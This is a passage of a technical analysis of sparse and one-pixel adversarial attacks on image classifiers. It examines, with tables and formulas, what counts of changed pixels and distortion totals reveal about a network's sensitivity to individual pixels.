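Whether a falling average means an easier attack depends on what one measures. The undefended model built on CLIP, a large pretrained image network, gives these figures on the seed photographs:

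| | 64×64 | 400×400 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel values | 12,288 | 480,000 | 39 times as many |
| Mean squared distortion | 0.00000174 | 0.000000173 | 10 times smaller |
| Total squared distortion | 0.021 | 0.083 | 3.9 times larger |
| L2 distance | 0.15 | 0.29 | 2.0 times larger |

The mean distortion an attacker needed per channel value fell tenfold, but there were 39 times as many values, so the total distortion rose almost fourfold. The number of changed pixels can likewise rise while their share of the image falls.

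CLIP is unusual because it resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it. The attack therefore changed images of different sizes, but the network always received the same number of pixels, so the resizing may cause part of the effect.

The total rises for some models and falls for others. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generated images, the mean fell about 130-fold and the total fell by a factor of 3.4. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on food, the mean fell only 5.6-fold and the total rose sevenfold. In the theory for random networks, the L2 norm of the gradient doesn't depend on image size, so the total should stay roughly constant and the mean should fall 39-fold. The trained models deviate from this in both directions, and no single exponent fits them all.

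These resizing experiments on trained networks measure distortion rather than the number of changed pixels, and the distortions can't be converted into counts. A total squared distortion of 0.083 is less than the 0.09 produced by changing a single channel value by 0.3. Two networks could need the same total distortion when an attack is allowed to change every pixel, even if one network's classification flips after a single full-range change and the other's only after hundreds.

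## What the counts say about sensitivity to single pixels

If changing five pixels flips a label, there are two possible reasons. The network's sensitivity may be concentrated, so that a few inputs carry far more weight than the rest, or it may be diffuse, so that many inputs carry moderate weight and the attack changes a few of them by a large amount. Cinà and colleagues suggest using sparse attacks to find the characteristics that most influence a network's decision, but a small count alone doesn't show that the network is unusually sensitive to the changed pixels.

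Two linear classifiers show why the count can't distinguish these cases. Each has 1,000 inputs that can each move by up to 1 to lower the margin, and the image has a margin of 4.5. The concentrated classifier has weight 1 on five inputs and 0 on the rest, while the diffuse classifier has weight 1 on all 1,000.

| Test | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs that flip the label | 5 | 5 |
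| Five random inputs, moved fully in the harmful direction | Almost never flip it | Always flip it |
| Fewest inputs if each may move by only 0.1 | Impossible | 46 |

Both classifiers have a count of five, but they respond differently when the pixels are chosen at random or when the size of each change is limited. Researchers have tried versions of both tests on real networks.

### Few pixels, large changes

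Changing only a few pixels can still produce a large L2 distance. A colour pixel has three channels, and each can change by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing $k$ pixels can produce an L2 distance of up to $\sqrt{3k}$. For five pixels this is 3.9, almost eight times the limit of 0.5 commonly set for attacks on all pixels on CIFAR-10. Spreading the same distance evenly over all 3,072 channel values would change each value by about 18 levels out of 255.

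The formula gives the maximum L2 distance, which an attack reaches only by moving every channel of the changed pixels from one extreme to the other. A mid-grey pixel can move only half as far, but changing one pixel is still usually enough to exceed an L2 distance of 0.5. Su and colleagues' successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 moved each channel by 123 to 145 levels on average, so their average L2 distance was at least $\sqrt3 \times 123/255 = 0.84$.

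Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the result of small changes to many inputs adding up to a large effect. Su and colleagues argue that this explanation might not be necessary, since changing one pixel can flip many labels. But they change that pixel by about half its range, so the experiment doesn't show that a small change to one pixel is enough. The same network could be vulnerable both to a large change in one pixel and to tiny changes in thousands.

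### Margin lost per pixel

If an attack changes $k$ pixels and turns image $x$ into $x'$, the average margin lost per pixel is

$$\frac{m(x)-m(x')}{k}.$$

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, on a standard CIFAR-10 network, restoring a randomly chosen changed pixel raised the margin by about 2.4 on average. If an image has a margin of 10 and each changed pixel lowers it by 2.4, the label is still correct after four changes, with a margin of 0.4. A fifth change lowers the margin to −2 and flips the label.

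On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, restoring a pixel raised the margin by 0.13, and on the four robust ImageNet networks by 0.03 to 0.06. Each network has its own scale of scores, so these figures don't show that ImageNet networks are 18 to 70 times less sensitive. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would make the change in margin per pixel ten times larger without changing any predicted label.

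To compare networks, the loss per pixel has to be divided by each network's usual margin, and this scaling makes a large difference in practice. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, restoring a pixel was worth 0.27, a ninth of the figure for the standard network. Yet the GRS attack needs only about three times as many pixels on the robust network. It leaves about 22% of all images correctly classified when it changes three pixels on the standard network or ten on the robust one.

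### Random pixels

The random control for *SparseFool* changed randomly chosen values in the image. For each colour channel, it changed the median number of values that SparseFool had changed. The control flipped 9.6% to 18.2% of the ImageNet labels, while SparseFool flipped 100%.

The sample included images that the networks had already misclassified, but these counted as flipped only if the predicted label changed. They may still have raised the flip rates, because a misclassified image is often close to another class. VGG-16 misclassifies about 28% of ImageNet images and had a random flip rate of 18.2%, so all of its random flips could in principle have come from misclassified images. If none did, random changes flipped 25% of the images that it classified correctly.

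The comparison with 100% exaggerates how much choosing the pixels helps. SparseFool changed as many values as each image needed, while the random control changed only the median number. Limited to that number, SparseFool would have flipped about half of the images, still three to five times as many as the control.

The control doesn't rule out diffuse sensitivity either, because its new values were also random. If 100 values have equal weight and each moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The total is typically about ten times the effect of one value, compared with 100 times if all the effects were in the same direction.

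A better control would pick random positions but give each pixel a harmful colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* comes close to this by interrupting searches and changing each untouched pixel, one at a time, to the colour indicated by the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, changing a pixel outside the top-ranked 0.1% lowered the margin by 0.013 on average. Restoring a pixel that the search had already changed raised the margin by 0.36, about 28 times as much. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing a typical new pixel slightly raised the margin.

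Some pixels therefore matter much more than others, which rules out the extreme diffuse case in the linear example. The factor of 28 is probably too high, though, because the search had kept its pixels for being effective, and because the recommended colour was the best of the eight extreme colours in only 36% of cases on this network.

An older experiment seems to show the opposite, but its strongest setting moved pixels far outside the range of valid colours. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) changed single pixels chosen at random in correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. At that setting, almost 80% of these pixels flipped the label.

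This result is nearly unavoidable in a ReLU network. If one pixel's value keeps increasing or decreasing, the class scores eventually change linearly with it, and the class whose score rises fastest wins. If each of the ten classes were equally likely to win, 90% of pixels would flip the label. The experiment shows that most pixels influence the output, but it doesn't measure how strong that influence is within the valid range.

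### Limiting how far each value may move

SparseFool also reports tests that limit how far each pixel value can move, using 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-101. Once a value could move by about 25 levels out of 255, allowing larger moves hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. The attack flipped every label at every limit tested.

If the effect of a change were proportional to its size, letting a pixel value change ten times as much could increase its effect up to tenfold, and the count should fall steeply. SparseFool's count does not, so either the effects level off after a small change or SparseFool makes poor use of the extra range. The second explanation is plausible because SparseFool's counts are loose upper bounds on the minimum. Its median on ResNet-101 was about 115 pixels, whereas GRS flips most images on a standard ResNet-50 by changing 20. The true minimum may therefore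 depend on the permitted range much more than SparseFool's count does.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, provide the best evidence for diffuse sensitivity. They ran three attacks, only on correctly classified images, that limit the total change (L1 distance) to 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. They then reran the attacks with a cap on how much each channel value could change. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and standard network, a cap of 32 levels or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success rate.

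On a standard CIFAR-10 WideResNet, one attack flipped 96.9% of the images without a cap on the change to each channel value, and 93.0% with a cap of 8 levels. Under that cap, using the full L1 distance of 4 requires changing at least 128 channel values. On what appears to be the same network, σ-zero changed a median of five values, which gives an L1 distance of at most 5. Labels can therefore flip when a few values change a lot or when more than a hundred change slightly, with a similar total change.

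To measure how widely a change is spread, Shirian and colleagues calculate the effective number of changed values,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The number of changed values is 5 when five values move by 1, and 50 when fifty values move by 0.1. For the same total change, capping how far one of the attacks could move each value raised the median count from 37 to 90 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 215 to 1,770 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The capped medians are 2.9% and 1.2% of all channel values. Sensitivity is diffuse in that the attack can use many values, but it doesn't need most of the image.

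In another test, they took finished CIFAR-10 attacks and capped every change at 16 levels, after which only 3.8% still worked. When they ran the same attack with this cap from the start, it succeeded on 91.9% of the images. A single solution can therefore be misleading, because it may depend on a few large changes even when the network has many other weak points.

Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. The clearest exceptions were two XCiT-S12 vision transformers trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, one of the two attacks tested lost more than 5% of its success at every cap, including the loosest cap of 64 levels.

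*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why L∞ training might concentrate sensitivity. If an attack can change every input value by up to $\varepsilon$, its largest effect, to first order, is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against such attacks penalises this sum, and penalties of this kind tend to push many entries to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for a close variant of adversarial training, in very wide two-layer ReLU networks with two classes.

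They also found sparser gradients in L∞-trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of their measures, the share of entries below a fixed threshold, would rise even if all entries shrank. But Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, rose too. Training against L2 attacks didn't raise Hoyer sparsity.

### Uneven gradients and additive effects

Before each swap, GRS uses the gradient to score how much changing each pixel should help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few values lie very far from the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The scores had a kurtosis of 11 to 31 on CIFAR-10, 55 on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, 128 on XCiT-S12 and 250 to 410 on the three robust ImageNet ResNets.

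If a small fraction of pixels share one high score and all others score zero, the kurtosis is roughly 1 divided by that fraction. A kurtosis of 400 would correspond to about 125 high-scoring pixels in an ImageNet image, and a kurtosis of 20 to about 50 in a CIFAR-10 image.

These scores are only predictions, and on robust ImageNet ResNets, changing the highest-ranked pixels can even raise the margin. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top-ranked pixel lowered the margin, but only by about a sixth to a fifth of the predicted amount. A very uneven gradient is therefore weak evidence that a few pixels dominate when their values change across the full range.

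Successful attacks also change many pixels whose gradients are not among the largest. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's greedy attack keeps pixel values within the valid range and doesn't use gradients. On ImageNet, about 23% of the pixels it chose were among the 10% with the largest gradients. That is more than twice the share expected by chance, but most of the chosen pixels were still outside that group.

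The loss per pixel is easiest to interpret if the effects of separate pixels add up. The effect of a swap closely matched the sum of its two halves' effects, which is good evidence that effects add up in single swaps but weaker evidence that they do in whole sets of pixels. Restoring a changed pixel usually had a much larger effect than changing a new one, so the restored pixel alone could produce a high correlation. The test also doesn't show whether the separate effects of 20 pixels add up to their joint effect.

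### Sensitive regions

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* follows a single changed pixel through a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Each convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of outputs, one for each of the layer's filters. The paper compares these maps before and after the change. For layer $i$, the propagation map records the largest difference over all filters $k$ at each position:

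$$PM_i = \max_k \left|FM_{i,k}-FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\right|.$$

In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Convolution makes this spread almost inevitable. With 3×3 filters, one pixel can affect 9 positions after one layer, 25 after two, and a 33×33 area after 16, which is larger than a CIFAR-10 image.

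The effect of a failed attack can spread through the network just as widely as that of a successful one. In two failures with similar propagation maps, the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52% and from 100% to 99%. The average differences for successful and failed attacks also looked alike. A wide spread therefore doesn't explain why a label flips, since the effect also has to favour a wrong class.

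The paper's relocation test, which repeated successful changes at other pixels, is more informative. The table gives its results for correctly classified images.

| Network | Successful attacks | Label flips at a neighbouring pixel | Label flips at a random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2,934 | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 1,638 | 31.3% | 3.1% |

The paper concludes that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed a single unit, rather than individual pixels. This fits the clusters found in exhaustive one-pixel checks on MNIST. But about two thirds of the moves to a neighbouring pixel failed, so the exact position also matters.

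The random moves suggest that some vulnerable areas extend beyond the immediate neighbourhood. A success rate of 3.1% means an average of about 32 of the 1,024 positions work per image, and only two or three of those are among the eight neighbours. However, much of this average could come from a few images that flip when a pixel is changed at almost any position.

*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents influence maps for one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image. In both maps, the sensitive areas lie mainly in or around the object. The two images were chosen for their high sensitivity, so they don't show how common this pattern is. SparseFool's changes to ImageNet images of animals also cluster around important areas such as the head, though they often spread elsewhere.

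Which pixels flip the label seems to depend more on the network than on the image. SparseFool's developers took the pixel changes made for one network and applied them to two others. The table shows the share of labels that flipped, next to the random control for the network being tested.

| Network under test | Random values | Changes made for VGG-16 | Changes made for ResNet-101 | Changes made for DenseNet-161 |
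|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 100% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% | 100% | 17.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 100% |

Changes made for another network do little better than random ones at flipping labels, and the differences mostly follow the number of changed pixels, which is lowest for VGG-16 and highest for DenseNet-161. For every 0.1% of the image changed, random values flip about 10% of VGG-16's labels, changes made for ResNet-101 flip 11%, and changes made for DenseNet-161 flip 10%. The comparison is rough because random changes always set pixels to extreme values and SparseFool's need not. But it gives little support to the idea that the pixels SparseFool chooses are important to any network.

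### Inferences from a count

If changing $k$ pixels flips a label, the margin has fallen from $m$ to below zero, so each changed pixel lowered it by more than $m/k$ on average. This holds even if the attack changed more pixels than necessary.

An upper limit on sensitivity requires a certificate, which is a proof that no set of $k-1$ pixels can flip the label. Changing any $k-1$ pixels then lowers the margin $m$ by at most $m/(k-1)$ per pixel on average. For example, if the margin is 10 and the true minimum is five pixels, some set of five lowers the margin by an average of more than 2 per pixel, but no set of four lowers it by an average of more than 2.5. If five is only the count that an attack reached, the limit of 2.5 does not follow, because a single pixel might have been enough.

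Neither bound shows how the network responds to a slight change in one of these pixels, which would require limiting the size of each change. A successful attack also doesn't show whether the chosen pixels are special, because it doesn't measure how much the other pixels could affect the classification in their own most harmful colours. A higher count on one network than on another is evidence of lower sensitivity only if the attack comes about equally close to the true minimum on both.
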